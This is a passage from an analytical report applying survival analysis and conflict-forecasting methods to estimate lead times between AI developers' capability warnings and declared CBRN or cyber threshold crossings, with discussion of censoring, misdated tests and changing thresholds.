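The sampling correction also requires τ, which conflict researchers can usually supply because historians have good lists of wars. Zelig, a statistical package that implements both corrections, accepts a range for τ instead of a single value, but a regulator would have little basis for choosing even a range for AI thresholds.

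The formula also cannot correct for a biased choice of cases. King and Zeng give the example of comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of healthy Americans. The patients differ from the sample in having sought medical care as well as in having cancer. Similarly, if a researcher took threshold crossings from developers that publish long safety reports and non-crossings from the whole industry, openness would look like a cause of crossings.

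### Forecasts of coups and revolts

The Task Force later commissioned forecasts from a team at Duke University, which used duration models. In *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014) forecast changes of leader that break a country's rules or conventions, such as coups, successful revolts and resignations forced by protests. They combined seven split-population models, including one about protest and another about unrest spreading from neighbouring countries.

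Their data cover up to 168 countries from March 2001 to March 2014 and contain 45 irregular changes. The base rate was 0.17% per country per month. In a test period that they had kept out of the estimation, the combined model had an 84% chance of giving a higher risk to a randomly chosen month with an irregular change than to a randomly chosen month without one. This is a respectable score, but it does not depend on the base rate and so says nothing about the number of false alarms. Over the whole period, including the years used to build the model, the results depended on the cut-off for an alarm:

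| Monthly probability that triggers an alarm | Changes caught | Changes missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43% | 22 | 22 | 2,199 | 1% |
| 1.6% | 4 | 40 | 77 | 5% |

The stricter cut-off looks better if near misses count as useful alarms. Of its 77 false alarms, 38 came within six months of an irregular change, and counting them would raise the share of useful alarms from 5% to 52%. The 52% figure is less impressive if some of those alarms came just after the change, and Beger and colleagues do not say how many did. The model still missed 40 of the 44 changes at that cut-off.

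The forecasts had a well-known success in Thailand, where the army seized power on 22 May 2014. *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014), posted that day on the forecasters' blog, Predictive Heuristics, reports that Thailand had been fourth on their list for April to September, with a probability of 9%. (Another version of the forecast gives 6% and fifth place.) When a reader objected that 9% meant a 91% chance of no irregular change, Beger replied that it was about 50 times the base rate. But he was comparing a six-month probability with a one-month base rate. The six-month base rate is about 1%, so the forecast was about nine times as high.

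One success is also little evidence of how good the whole list was. In Beger and colleagues' published version, the probabilities for the top 20 countries add up to about 1.2, so if the forecast was well calibrated, about one of them should have had an irregular change in those six months and the other 19 would have been false alarms.

The forecast also gave little useful notice. It used data up to the end of March, 52 days before the coup, but the researchers delivered it on 8 May, 14 days before the coup. They later became faster. *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes* (Ward and Beger, 2017) reports that they issued new six-month forecasts every month during 2015, between five days and two weeks after each period had begun. An AI developer also loses lead time while it analyses test results and decides what they mean.

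The forecasters missed Yemen, where President Hadi resigned in January 2015 and fled to Saudi Arabia in March. Their main list for the first half of that year had seven countries, and a paper they had not yet made public added 25 more for readers who were more concerned about missing an event than about false alarms. Yemen ranked 33rd, one place below the end of the longer list, after ranking third in their forecast for mid-2014.

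Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015) traced Yemen's lower ranking mostly to changes in the researchers' own data and models. They had added data from the 1990s, changed the models slightly, and replaced some suspicious estimates of how many Yemenis were excluded from political power. Yemen ranked high only if they undid all three changes, including the one that was probably an improvement. If reasonable choices about data can move a country by 30 places in a set of more than 150, a ranking of a few AI developers could be even more sensitive to such choices.

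### Forecasting the length of a spell

These forecasts all give the chance of an event within a period, but a developer would prefer an estimate of the waiting time itself. In *Every Story Has a Beginning, Middle, and an End*, Chiba, Metternich and Ward (2013) tried to produce such estimates for civil conflict. Earlier studies had usually modelled peace and war separately. Chiba and colleagues modelled the peace before a conflict, the conflict and the peace after it together, reasoning that people decide whether to fight partly by what they expect the fighting and its aftermath to be like.

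Their model gives peace and conflict each a Weibull distribution and links them with a copula, a function that combines separate distributions into a joint one. The length of the last war can therefore change the forecast for the current peace, and vice versa. They estimated this dependence at 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is weak. The model also allows for countries that are immune from conflict. With that allowance, the hazard of a new conflict rose with time at peace, whereas it fell in the separate model, which has no such allowance.

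Chiba and colleagues estimated the models on data up to the end of 2004 and used them to predict the length of spells that ended between 2005 and 2008. For 12 spells of peace, the median error was 759 days with the joint model and 4,818 days with the separate one. For six conflicts, it was 1,238 days with the joint model and 1,650 days with the separate one.

The test behind the apparently enormous improvement for peace favours models that predict short spells. At the end of 2004, 160 spells of peace were still open. Chiba and colleagues scored only the 12 that ended in the next four years and left out the other 148 or so, which repeats the mistake of averaging only finished cases. Both models predicted too long a peace in all 12 cases, as one would expect when the sample contains only spells that ended early. The joint model's predictions were shorter every time, so they were closer to the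 actual durations. A fair test would also check how many of the other 148 the joint model had wrongly predicted would end by 2008.

The conflict forecasts have a different flaw, which is that they ignore how long each war had already lasted. Burundi's conflict began in October 1994 and had been going on for 3,727 days by the end of 2004, but the joint model's prediction for its total length was 654 days. Five of the six conflicts had already outlasted their predictions on the day from which the researchers were forecasting. For a spell that has lasted until time s, the expected total length is

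E(T | T > s) = s + (1 / S(s)) × ∫ₛ^∞ S(u) du.

With the estimated Weibull shape of about 0.55, this gives Burundi roughly 2,300 more days of conflict, but it actually had 616. The corrected forecast is still poor, though its error is less than half that of the original. A developer whose warning has been open for six months would also need an estimate that accounts for the time already elapsed, because the average for new warnings would be right only if the hazard were constant.

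### First outbreaks and relapses

Conflict is easier to predict where there has been conflict recently. In Chiba and colleagues' data, 59% of the peace periods that followed a civil conflict had ended in another one by the end of 2004. Their model implies that when a two-sided war over control of the government ends without a victory or an agreement, the peace that follows lasts about an eighth as long as peace in a country with no earlier conflict in the data. This comparison applies only to countries that are not immune to conflict.

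Mueller and Rauh (2022), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, found that a simple model based on recent violence can predict relapses into conflict fairly well. Countries with a long history of peace lack this warning sign, and outbreaks there are so rare that false alarms are hard to avoid. Mueller and Rauh looked for subtler signs in the topics of more than four million newspaper articles. The news improved predictions, especially for countries with a long peace, but first outbreaks remained much harder to predict than relapses.

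Goldstone and colleagues' results apply mostly to conflicts that are harder to predict. They treated conflicts less than five years apart as a single episode, so their count of new onsets left out quick relapses, which would have been the easiest to predict.

The first time any developer crosses a particular AI threshold is like a country's first war, because there are no earlier crossings to show what the warning signs look like. A first crossing should still be easier to predict than a first war, provided that the tests measure the right abilities. A developer can measure some of the abilities that make up a dangerous capability and watch them improve from one model to the next, whereas nobody can measure how far a peaceful country is from war. AI capabilities have also mostly kept improving, while peace can last indefinitely. Once one developer has crossed a threshold, its rivals' first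 crossings have some precedent, although their models and tests may differ.

### When the past rate no longer applies

The instability model's predictions became less accurate after it was published. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found that its predictive power had varied a great deal over the decades, peaked in 1995–2004, the period of the original test, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which surprised most forecasters by breaking out in autocracies, did not fully explain the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems in models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time. By contrast, Hegre (2021) found that the live forecasts of ViEWS, a conflict warning system at Uppsala University, had performed about as well as its developers expected, though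 over a much shorter period.

A change in a rate can take a very long time to detect. There have been few very large wars between states since 1945, and many scholars think that war has become less likely. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, tested this by comparing the record of 95 wars from 1823 to 2003 with simulated histories. In the simulations, wars start at a constant average rate and their sizes come from a fixed distribution that includes a few enormous wars. Peaceful stretches like the one since 1945 were not unusual in these histories. Clauset estimated that the present one would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it could be distinguished from chance.

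AI developers would not have to wait a century to detect a change in the hazard, because detection depends on the number of events rather than the number of years. But there are few events. Suppose a regulator has seen four crossings when a new training method doubles the hazard. The standard error from those four crossings alone is about 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, and a doubling is a change of 0.69, or less than 1.4 standard errors. Even an unlimited number of later crossings would not make the difference significant at the 5% level, because the old rate would still be too uncertain. The hazard would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 for the difference to be significant.

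## The record of AI capability warnings and threshold crossings

Since early 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published enough to identify five spells, each starting with a warning and ending when the developer declares that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Three ended within five months, and the other two were still open after more than a year. If all five share one constant hazard, the mean lead time is about 13 months, but the data are compatible with a mean anywhere from four months to five years.

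### Five spells from warning to threshold

Developers often give only the month of a test or release. In those cases, the table below uses the 15th. It uses 25 March for "late March" and 15 December for "late 2025". CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Developer and domain | Indicator | Last evaluation below the threshold | First declaration at or above it | Status and length |
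|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN | 24 February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | Ended after 87 days |
| OpenAI, biology | 25 February 2025, "on the cusp" warning | o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | ChatGPT agent, 17 July 2025 | Ended after 142 days |
| OpenAI, cyber | Late 2025, warning about coming models | Models before February 2026 | February 2026 | Ended after about 62 days |
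| Google DeepMind, cyber | Late March 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | None by August 2026 | Open after about 508 days |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN | 1 August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | None by August 2026 | Open after about 379 days |

Anthropic ties each of its capability thresholds to a set of safeguards. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the set for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use CBRN weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not need these safeguards, but the company had started preparing them because it believed there was a growing risk that its next models would meet the threshold. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its system card on 24 February (Wu, 2025, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*) and announced ASL-3 safeguards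 for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*).

OpenAI's biology spell is the 142-day wait described earlier, but its start date is debatable. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes June 2025 as the time when OpenAI's models were approaching the High threshold for biology and the company set out its safeguard plans. If the first warning came in June, the lead time was between 17 and 46 days.

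OpenAI's first cyber spell is the shortest of the five. The company issued its warning in late 2025 and deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The lead time is two months counting from mid-December, or three counting from mid-November.

Google DeepMind's spells start when a model reaches a formal alert threshold, whereas the other two companies' warnings were forecasts about coming models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in late March 2025, was the first model to reach the cyber alert threshold. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had still not published a safety report for the model, so the public learned of the alert some time after the spell began. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) mentioned the alert on 1 August, and counting from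 that day would shorten the spell from 508 days to 379.

Gemini 3 Pro met Google DeepMind's cyber alert threshold in November 2025. The alert was still in force in August 2026, and the company had not declared a crossing of the critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro also met the alert threshold, and ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* quotes its February 2026 model card as reporting an increase in cyber capabilities over Gemini 3 Pro. Because of the alert, the company ran extra cyber tests on two smaller models and found both below the critical level, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026). It then evaluated another model in full, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports the same result. For the next model, in September, the company inferred from the August results that a crossing was unlikely, according to Google DeepMind's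 *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026).

The exposure in the table ends in mid-August and leaves out a more capable model that Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) on 30 September. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the model's cyber and CBRN assessments. The calculations below leave the model's status open, except for one check of how much it could affect the results.

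Google DeepMind's CBRN spell is harder to interpret. When Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold on 1 August 2025, the company did not know whether the model had also reached the critical level. By November it had decided that the model had not reached it, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It had also revised its rules, and under the new ones Gemini 3 Pro did not meet even the alert threshold. Gemini 3.7 Flash met the alert threshold in August 2026. The table records all of this as one continuous spell.

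### From High to Critical

The level above High in OpenAI's rules is Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model still in development. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical, and it released the model two days later (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The evidence for this crossing was unusually direct, because in expert-led tests against a hardened browser, Astra found unknown vulnerabilities and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands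 on the host computer.

The step from High to Critical took about 198 days, or 6.5 months, counted from mid-February. It does not belong with the five spells above because it began with a crossing rather than a warning. Its length depends on how far apart OpenAI placed the two levels and how fast its models improved. The corresponding spell in biology began on 17 July 2025. OpenAI reported no Critical rating for biology in its two September announcements, so that spell counts as open after 411 days. One event in a combined 20 months of exposure gives a mean of 20 months between tiers, but the 95% interval of 3.6 to 790 months makes that estimate nearly useless.

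Counting the 25 days between OpenAI's two statements about Astra as a lead time would also be a mistake. Both statements concern the same model, which probably had most of the ability in question when OpenAI made the first one. The company spent those weeks gathering evidence and strengthening its safeguards, and it delayed parts of Astra's development and release to do so. The only notice before such a model existed was the High rating in February.

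### The hazard and its interval

With a constant hazard, the estimate for the five spells is again the number of events divided by the exposure. The spells add up to 1,178 days, or 38.7 months, and contain three declared crossings:

λ = 3 / 38.7 = 0.078 per month, for a mean lead time of 38.7 / 3 = 12.9 months.

The usual approximation for the interval works poorly with three events. An exact method instead asks which hazards are hard to reconcile with the number of crossings observed. If the hazard is λ and the exposure is T, the number of crossings follows a Poisson distribution with mean λT. The lower limit for λ is the value at which the chance of seeing d or more crossings is only 2.5%. The upper limit is the value at which the chance of seeing d or fewer is 2.5%. Poisson probabilities can be converted into those of the chi-square distribution, which gives

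lower limit = χ²(0.025; 2d) / 2T, and upper limit = χ²(0.975; 2d + 2) / 2T.

Here χ²(p; n) is the value below which a chi-square variable with n degrees of freedom falls with probability p. Dividing 1 by each limit gives the interval for the mean lead time.

The six invented spells, with four crossings in 30 months, can be used to check the approximate method. The limits for λ are 2.18 / 60 = 0.036 and 20.48 / 60 = 0.341 per month, so the mean of 7.5 months has an interval of 2.9 to 27.5 months. The approximate method gave 2.8 to 20 months, which has nearly the same lower limit but understates the upper one.

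For the five real spells, the limits are 1.24 / 77.4 and 17.53 / 77.4, and the mean of 12.9 months has an interval of 4.4 to 63 months. (The method assumes that the exposure was fixed in advance. Here it depends partly on when the crossings happened, which makes the interval slightly too wide if the model is otherwise right.)

If the mean lead time is 12.9 months, a developer that needs six months to put safeguards in place has a 37% chance of getting too little warning. That chance ranges from 9% to 74% across the interval for the mean. A developer could reasonably carry on as normal if the chance were 9% and stop training if it were 74%.

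The Kaplan–Meier curve, which assumes no particular shape for the hazard, gives a median lead time of 4.7 months, compared with 8.9 under the constant hazard. The curve falls to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 at the three crossings and then stays flat, so the estimated chance of a lead time under six months is 60%. The medians differ because all the crossings came early, while three quarters of the exposure comes from Google DeepMind's two open spells.

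### Leaving out one spell at a time

With so few spells, leaving out each one in turn and recalculating is a quick way to see how fragile the estimate is. The last two rows leave out a developer with two spells.

| Left out | Crossings | Exposure (months) | Mean lead time (months) | 95% interval (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 38.7 | 12.9 | 4.4–63 |
| Anthropic, CBRN | 2 | 35.8 | 17.9 | 5.0–148 |
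| OpenAI, biology | 2 | 34.0 | 17.0 | 4.7–141 |
| OpenAI, cyber | 2 | 36.7 | 18.3 | 5.1–151 |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | 3 | 22.0 | 7.3 | 2.5–36 |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN | 3 | 26.2 | 8.7 | 3.0–42 |
| Both OpenAI spells | 1 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 5.7–1,264 |
| Both Google DeepMind spells | 3 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 1.1–15 |

The overall mean is 12.9 months, but it ranges from 7.3 to 18.3 months depending on which spell is left out, and from 3.2 to 32 months depending on which developer is left out. The uncertain start dates have little effect by comparison. If OpenAI's biology spell began in mid-June 2025 instead of February, the mean would fall only to 11.7 months.

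Gemini 4 Argon could change the mean more. If the model is below both critical levels, extending the two open spells to 30 September raises the mean to 13.9 months. If it has reached both, there are five crossings and the mean falls to 8.3 months.

Every crossing in the data set is from Anthropic or OpenAI, and both open spells are from Google DeepMind. This could be chance, since if all five lead times came from the same distribution, the three from Anthropic and OpenAI would be the three shortest one time in ten. But there is good reason to expect a difference, because Google DeepMind's alert thresholds include a safety buffer, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI issued their warnings when they already thought one of their next models might cross a threshold. If these are different kinds of indicator, the pooled mean of 12.9 months describes neither.

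Alternatively, some of the warnings may be false alarms. A split-population model, which allows for spells that never end, fits the data best when 39% of warnings are false alarms and genuine warnings have a mean lead time of 3.4 months. The data are 2.4 times as likely under this model as under a single constant hazard, but this is weak evidence because the split-population model has an extra parameter. If a developer has a genuine warning and needs six months to respond, the chance that its safeguards would come too late is 83% under the split-population model and 37% under the constant hazard.

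### Crossings that nobody measured

All three crossings in the data set are precautionary declarations. Anthropic's rules require the stronger safeguards if a model reaches a threshold or if the company has not established that the model is far enough below it. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3. Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes the company's reasoning that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent was High in biology, and it said that it "treated" the first High cyber model as High.

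A declaration of this kind records when a developer lost confidence that its model was safe. That may happen well before the model becomes dangerous, or afterwards if earlier tests missed something. A developer with weak tests might also be unable to rule out that its model has crossed a threshold, even when a better test would show that the threshold is still far away. Its recorded lead time would then be too short.

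Further analysis settled Google DeepMind's doubts about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which shows how a precautionary declaration can turn out. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably have counted the company's first finding as a threshold crossing.

The estimate depends heavily on which standard an analyst applies to all three companies:

| What counts as a crossing | Crossings | Exposure (months) | Mean lead time (months) |
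|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer's own final decision | 3 | 38.7 | 12.9 |
| Any failure to rule out the threshold | 4 | 26.2 | 6.6 |
| Only a positive finding that a model is above it | 0 | 38.7 | No estimate |

Under the middle rule, the Deep Think spell counts as a crossing with a lead time of zero, because the alert and the failure to rule out the critical level came on the same day. The interval for the mean lead time is then 2.6 to 24 months.

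Under the strictest rule there are no crossings, so the best estimate of the hazard is zero. If the hazard is a constant λ, the chance of no crossings in 38.7 months is exp(−38.7λ), which drops to 5% when λ is 0.077 per month. This gives a 95% upper limit on the hazard, and so a lower limit of 12.9 months on the mean time to a crossing. These limits are not trustworthy, because they assume that observation of the Anthropic and OpenAI spells stopped at random. It stopped when the companies made their declarations, which they did because the models seemed close to the threshold, so the censoring is informative.

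Google DeepMind's negative findings involve judgement too. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, some of the experts who tried to misuse the model obtained accurate and usable information for every stage of both CBRN scenarios tested. The company still placed the model below the critical level, because the average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model to get some of the details. A more cautious company could have declared a crossing based on the same results.

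The dates are also uncertain, because the crossings are interval-censored and a developer may have held a model back before announcing it.

### Thresholds that changed during the wait

A spell has a clear meaning only if the threshold stays the same throughout. When Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the CBRN alert, the critical level meant giving a "low-resourced actor" significant help with scientific protocols that would substantially increase its ability to cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind revised its framework on 22 September 2025. The new level covers actors with low to medium resources and applies if the model's help would add expected harm "at severe scale". The company described the new version as better calibrated to real-world harm.

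The same model could meet one of these definitions but not the other. The new one might be easier to meet because it covers more kinds of attacker, or harder because it also requires evidence about real-world harm. The alert stopped under the new definition. Gemini 3 Pro fell below the new alert threshold, even though it scored significantly higher than Deep Think on one set of biology benchmarks and about the same on another.

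An analyst could therefore right-censor the CBRN spell at 52 days, when the definition changed, and start a new one with Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026. The new spell has no exposure yet. Splitting the spell this way lowers the overall mean from 12.9 to 9.3 months, although no model has become more capable. The analyst must also assume that Google DeepMind's reason for changing the definition was not that a crossing was close, which nobody outside the company can check.

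The cyber alert remained in place after the rules changed, but it has become less informative. Google DeepMind tests hacking skills with a set of challenges that included 12 hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved four of these in August 2025, and by November Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11. The company had by then added 13 even harder challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them from start to finish. Both models have the same status in the spell data, above the alert threshold and below the critical level. A regulator who looked only at the status would have missed the rise from four to 11 solved challenges in less than four months.

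Google DeepMind changed the framework again on 17 April 2026, adding a new kind of threshold called a tracked capability level, according to a later update to its announcement of the September revision (Google DeepMind, 2025). To compare spells, an analyst has to record which version of the rules applied to each evaluation, and each new version leaves fewer strictly comparable spells.

### Warnings and crossings that are missing

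A spell enters the data set only if a developer issued a warning and had a threshold for its models to cross. This rule can exclude extensive testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists Anthropic's cyber tests, which included 23 private hacking challenges and attacks on simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers. But Anthropic's policy had no formal capability threshold for cyberattacks at the time, so no result on these tests could have ended a spell.

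xAI provides a similar case. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company named the model's expert-level biology abilities as its area of highest concern and reported that they significantly exceeded human expert baselines. An analyst could treat this as an indicator and start a spell on 20 August 2025. To end it, the analyst would need xAI to declare a crossing of some threshold, or would have to apply another company's threshold to xAI's models.

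These omissions can bias the estimate in either direction. If a model crosses a threshold without any earlier warning, its lead time is zero, but the case is missing from the data because no indicator marked the start of a spell. Adding one such case to the five spells would lower the mean from 12.9 to 9.7 months. A developer may also leave a worrying result unpublished when no threshold crossing follows. Adding one unpublished warning that had gone a year without a crossing would raise the mean to 16.9 months.

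Publication may also depend on how close the threshold seems. If developers publish warnings only when they expect a crossing within months, those warnings will have short lead times even if internal indicators appear much earlier. A lead time estimated from published warnings would then be roughly right for a regulator who relies on them but too short for a developer who can see its own test results.

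### Shared methods and timing

The exact interval assumes that the three crossings are independent. Anthropic and OpenAI issued their February 2025 warnings one day apart, and both warnings covered biological weapons. Both companies then declared a crossing by mid-July. They may have been responding to the same advance in training methods, in which case the two spells provide little more evidence than one would.

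The companies also share methods of evaluation. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members discuss how to test for dangerous capabilities. The forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes an emerging consensus among members on the main cyber thresholds and on how to tell whether a model has reached them. The forum also coordinated and helped fund a randomised trial of whether AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, help novices with laboratory work relevant to biological weapons. Google DeepMind used the trial's preliminary results when assessing Gemini 3 Pro. If several companies rely on one trial and its results are misleading, their ratings will all be wrong at the same time.

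There are too few spells to estimate how strong this dependence is, but its effect on the interval is easy to calculate. If the three crossings contain as much information as two independent ones and the mean stays at 12.9 months, the interval widens from 4.4–63 months to 3.6–107 months. If they contain only as much as one, it widens to 2.3–510 months. The upper end changes most because the data become worse at ruling out longer warnings, which does not give a regulator a reason to expect them.

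### How few covariates the data can support

A common rule of thumb is to have about ten events for each covariate in a duration model. By that standard, three crossings are too few to support even one covariate.

The three CBRN and biology spells contain two crossings in 20.0 months of exposure, and the two cyber spells contain one in 18.7 months. The estimated hazard is therefore 1.9 times as high in biology as in cyber. But an approximate 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.17 to 21, so the true hazard could be higher in either domain.

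Adding the developer as a covariate fails in another way. None of Google DeepMind's spells has ended, so a Cox model with one variable for whether a spell belongs to the company gives an estimated hazard ratio of zero. Taken literally, this would mean that the company's models can never reach a critical level. The coefficient diverges to minus infinity, and the software either reports an error or prints a large, meaningless number.

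Even if developers published how much computing power they used for training, three crossings would be too few to separate its effect from that of differences in how developers define their indicators.

If the hazard is constant, eight independent crossings would be enough to estimate the mean lead time to within about a factor of two. Estimating the effect of a covariate would take many more. The three crossings so far happened within a year after the February 2025 warnings. At that rate, the next five would take more than a year and a half, and by then the pace of AI development or the thresholds may have changed. A developer that has to act sooner will need prior information, such as expert forecasts, to narrow the estimate.

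## What periodic testing hides: censored and misdated crossings

The crossing dates in the spell record are the dates of test results and announcements. A capability arises at some point during training, and the developer learns of it at the next suitable test, perhaps months later. The same is true of the indicator that starts the spell. Some crossings never get a date, because the tests miss them or the developer never releases the model.

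### Two tests instead of one date

Suppose a regulator knows the day on which an indicator appeared, and the developer then tests for the dangerous capability every three months. The test at month 3 is negative and the test at month 6 is positive. If both results are right, the crossing happened somewhere in between. The probability of this is the chance that the wait lasts longer than three months, minus the chance that it lasts longer than six:

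likelihood contribution = S(left) − S(right).

With a constant hazard and a mean lead time of 7.5 months, the probability that a lead time ends between 3 and 6 months is exp(−3/7.5) − exp(−6/7.5) = 0.670 − 0.449 = 0.221, or about 22%. In the likelihood, a probability of this form replaces λ exp(−λt) for each finished spell without adding any parameters, while open spells still contribute S(t).

The common shortcut is to record the crossing at month 6, when the test found it. This overstates lead times because every crossing happened before its recorded date. If tests are Δ months apart, the chance that an open spell ends before the next test is p = 1 − exp(−λΔ), and the average recorded lead time is Δ/p. The table shows the results when the true mean is 7.5 months.

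| Time between tests | Mean if the crossing gets the test date | Mean if it gets the midpoint between tests | Spells in which one test finds both indicator and crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8.0 months | 7.5 months | 6% |
| 3 months | 9.1 months | 7.6 months | 18% |
| 6 months | 10.9 months | 7.9 months | 31% |

Dating each crossing to the midpoint between tests removes most of the error in the mean, but using test dates also distorts the shape of the hazard. With tests every three months, nobody can record a crossing in the first three months of a spell, so the hazard appears to start at zero and rise. A Weibull model with the same mean and spread as the recorded dates has a shape parameter of about 1.2, although the true hazard is constant. A regulator could wrongly conclude that warnings become more urgent with time.

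The last column of the table applies when the indicator also comes from a periodic test. If quarterly tests first show the indicator at month 3 and the dangerous capability at month 9, the true lead time was between three and nine months. The detection delays at the two ends cancel on average if indicators arise at random times relative to the tests, so the mean of the recorded lead times is correct. But some lead times are recorded as zero because a single test finds both the indicator and the capability. An analyst who leaves these cases out because the developer got no warning will get a mean of 9.1 months with quarterly tests, instead of 7.5.

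The formula changes the estimate for the five real spells only slightly. Replacing each exact crossing date with the window in which the crossing could have happened, while still treating the warning dates as exact, lowers the mean lead time from 12.9 to 11.5 months. Because there are only three crossings, chance affects the estimate far more than imprecise dates do.

Test scores might narrow a window further. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's researchers map capability thresholds to test scores and prepare safeguards according to forecasts of when a model will reach those thresholds. The researchers assume that general capabilities will not jump far when inputs such as computing power grow gradually, but they explicitly assume no limit on progress per month. Their assumption therefore supports interpolating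 between two scores by the inputs used, but not by the time elapsed. If a score rises from 40 to 70 between tests three months apart and the threshold is 60, steady progress would put the crossing at month 2. If the whole gain came from a training run in the last two weeks, the crossing would be about five days before the second test.

### Rounded dates in the study of civil wars

Conflict researchers have the same problem when their data give only the years in which a war began and ended. Desmarais (2008), in *Discrete Measurement, Continuous Time and Event History Modeling*, shows that subtracting the years can make the shorter of two wars appear longer. A war from 1 January 1991 to 31 December 1992 lasts 730 days but is recorded as one year, while a war from 31 December 1991 to 1 January 1993 lasts 367 days but is recorded as two. Because the true duration of a war recorded as M years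 can lie anywhere between M − 1 and M + 1, Desmarais uses S(M − 1) − S(M + 1) as the likelihood contribution. This is an approximation, because it gives every length in that range equal weight although lengths near M fit more combinations of start and end dates.

Desmarais simulated spells with a known covariate effect, rounded their dates and tried to recover the effect, 1,000 times for each combination of model and sample size. The models were the Cox, Weibull and lognormal (in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve). Treating the rounded dates as exact produced typical errors 119% to 673% as large as those from the interval method. In the Cox simulations, where the true effect was 0.3, increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 spells reduced the typical error from 0.092 to 0.028 with the interval method, but only from 0.110 to 0.105 when the dates were treated as exact.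 The second reduction was small because a larger sample reduces random error but not bias.

On average, the correction reduced the bias to about 4% of its original size. The corrected estimates varied about twice as much from sample to sample, because rounded dates contain little information.

These error sizes probably apply only to very coarse dates. In the Cox simulation code printed in the thesis, more than 60% of the spells are shorter than the time unit used to date them, although the thesis reports a median length of 17 units. Rounding should matter much less for spells that last many units. AI lead times of two to five months, measured with quarterly tests, are closer to the coarse case.

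Desmarais also re-analysed Fearon's data on civil wars, where the differences were smaller. The interval method changed the estimated covariate effects by 5% to 15% and increased their standard errors by 15% to 21%. One effect, that of whether the two sides' territories were contiguous, lost statistical significance in one of the three models.

More importantly, all three models showed the hazard of peace rising as a war went on when the rounded dates were treated as exact, with a Weibull shape of about 1.2. With the interval method, the rise was not significant in any of them. Desmarais concludes that the hazard is constant, but a nonsignificant result shows only that annual dates are too coarse to tell whether it rises. A few AI spells dated by quarterly tests will not settle this question, since 128 wars could not.

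### Capabilities and indicators that predate the observer

A developer may first test for a capability after its models already have it. The crossing is then left-censored, and if the test takes place t months after the indicator, the spell contributes 1 − S(t) to the likelihood. With a mean lead time of 7.5 months and a first test at three months, this is 33%. Using the test date as the crossing date overstates the lead time. Leaving the spell out also biases the average upward, because spells that end before the first test tend to be the shortest.

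In two of the three declared crossings in the record, Anthropic's for CBRN and OpenAI's for cyber, the first rating listed after the warning was already at the threshold, so the record does not rule out a crossing within days of the warning. A developer can reduce this uncertainty by running each new test on stored copies of its older models.

Left truncation, a different error, arises when people recognise an indicator only in hindsight. Suppose a regulator realises in June that a test score from March was a warning sign. It lists the developers whose models produced such scores in March and have not crossed the threshold by June, and follows them from then on. The list omits any developer that crossed in April or May.

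If the regulator counts each spell from March, every spell on the list includes three months in which it could not have ended, because spells that ended in those months are not on the list. With a constant hazard and a true mean of 7.5 months, the recorded lead times average 10.5 months, and a third of all spells are missing. To correct this, the analyst counts exposure only from June by dividing each spell's likelihood contribution by S(3), the chance of lasting long enough to get onto the list. A crossing at month t then contributes λ exp(−λt) / exp(−3λ).

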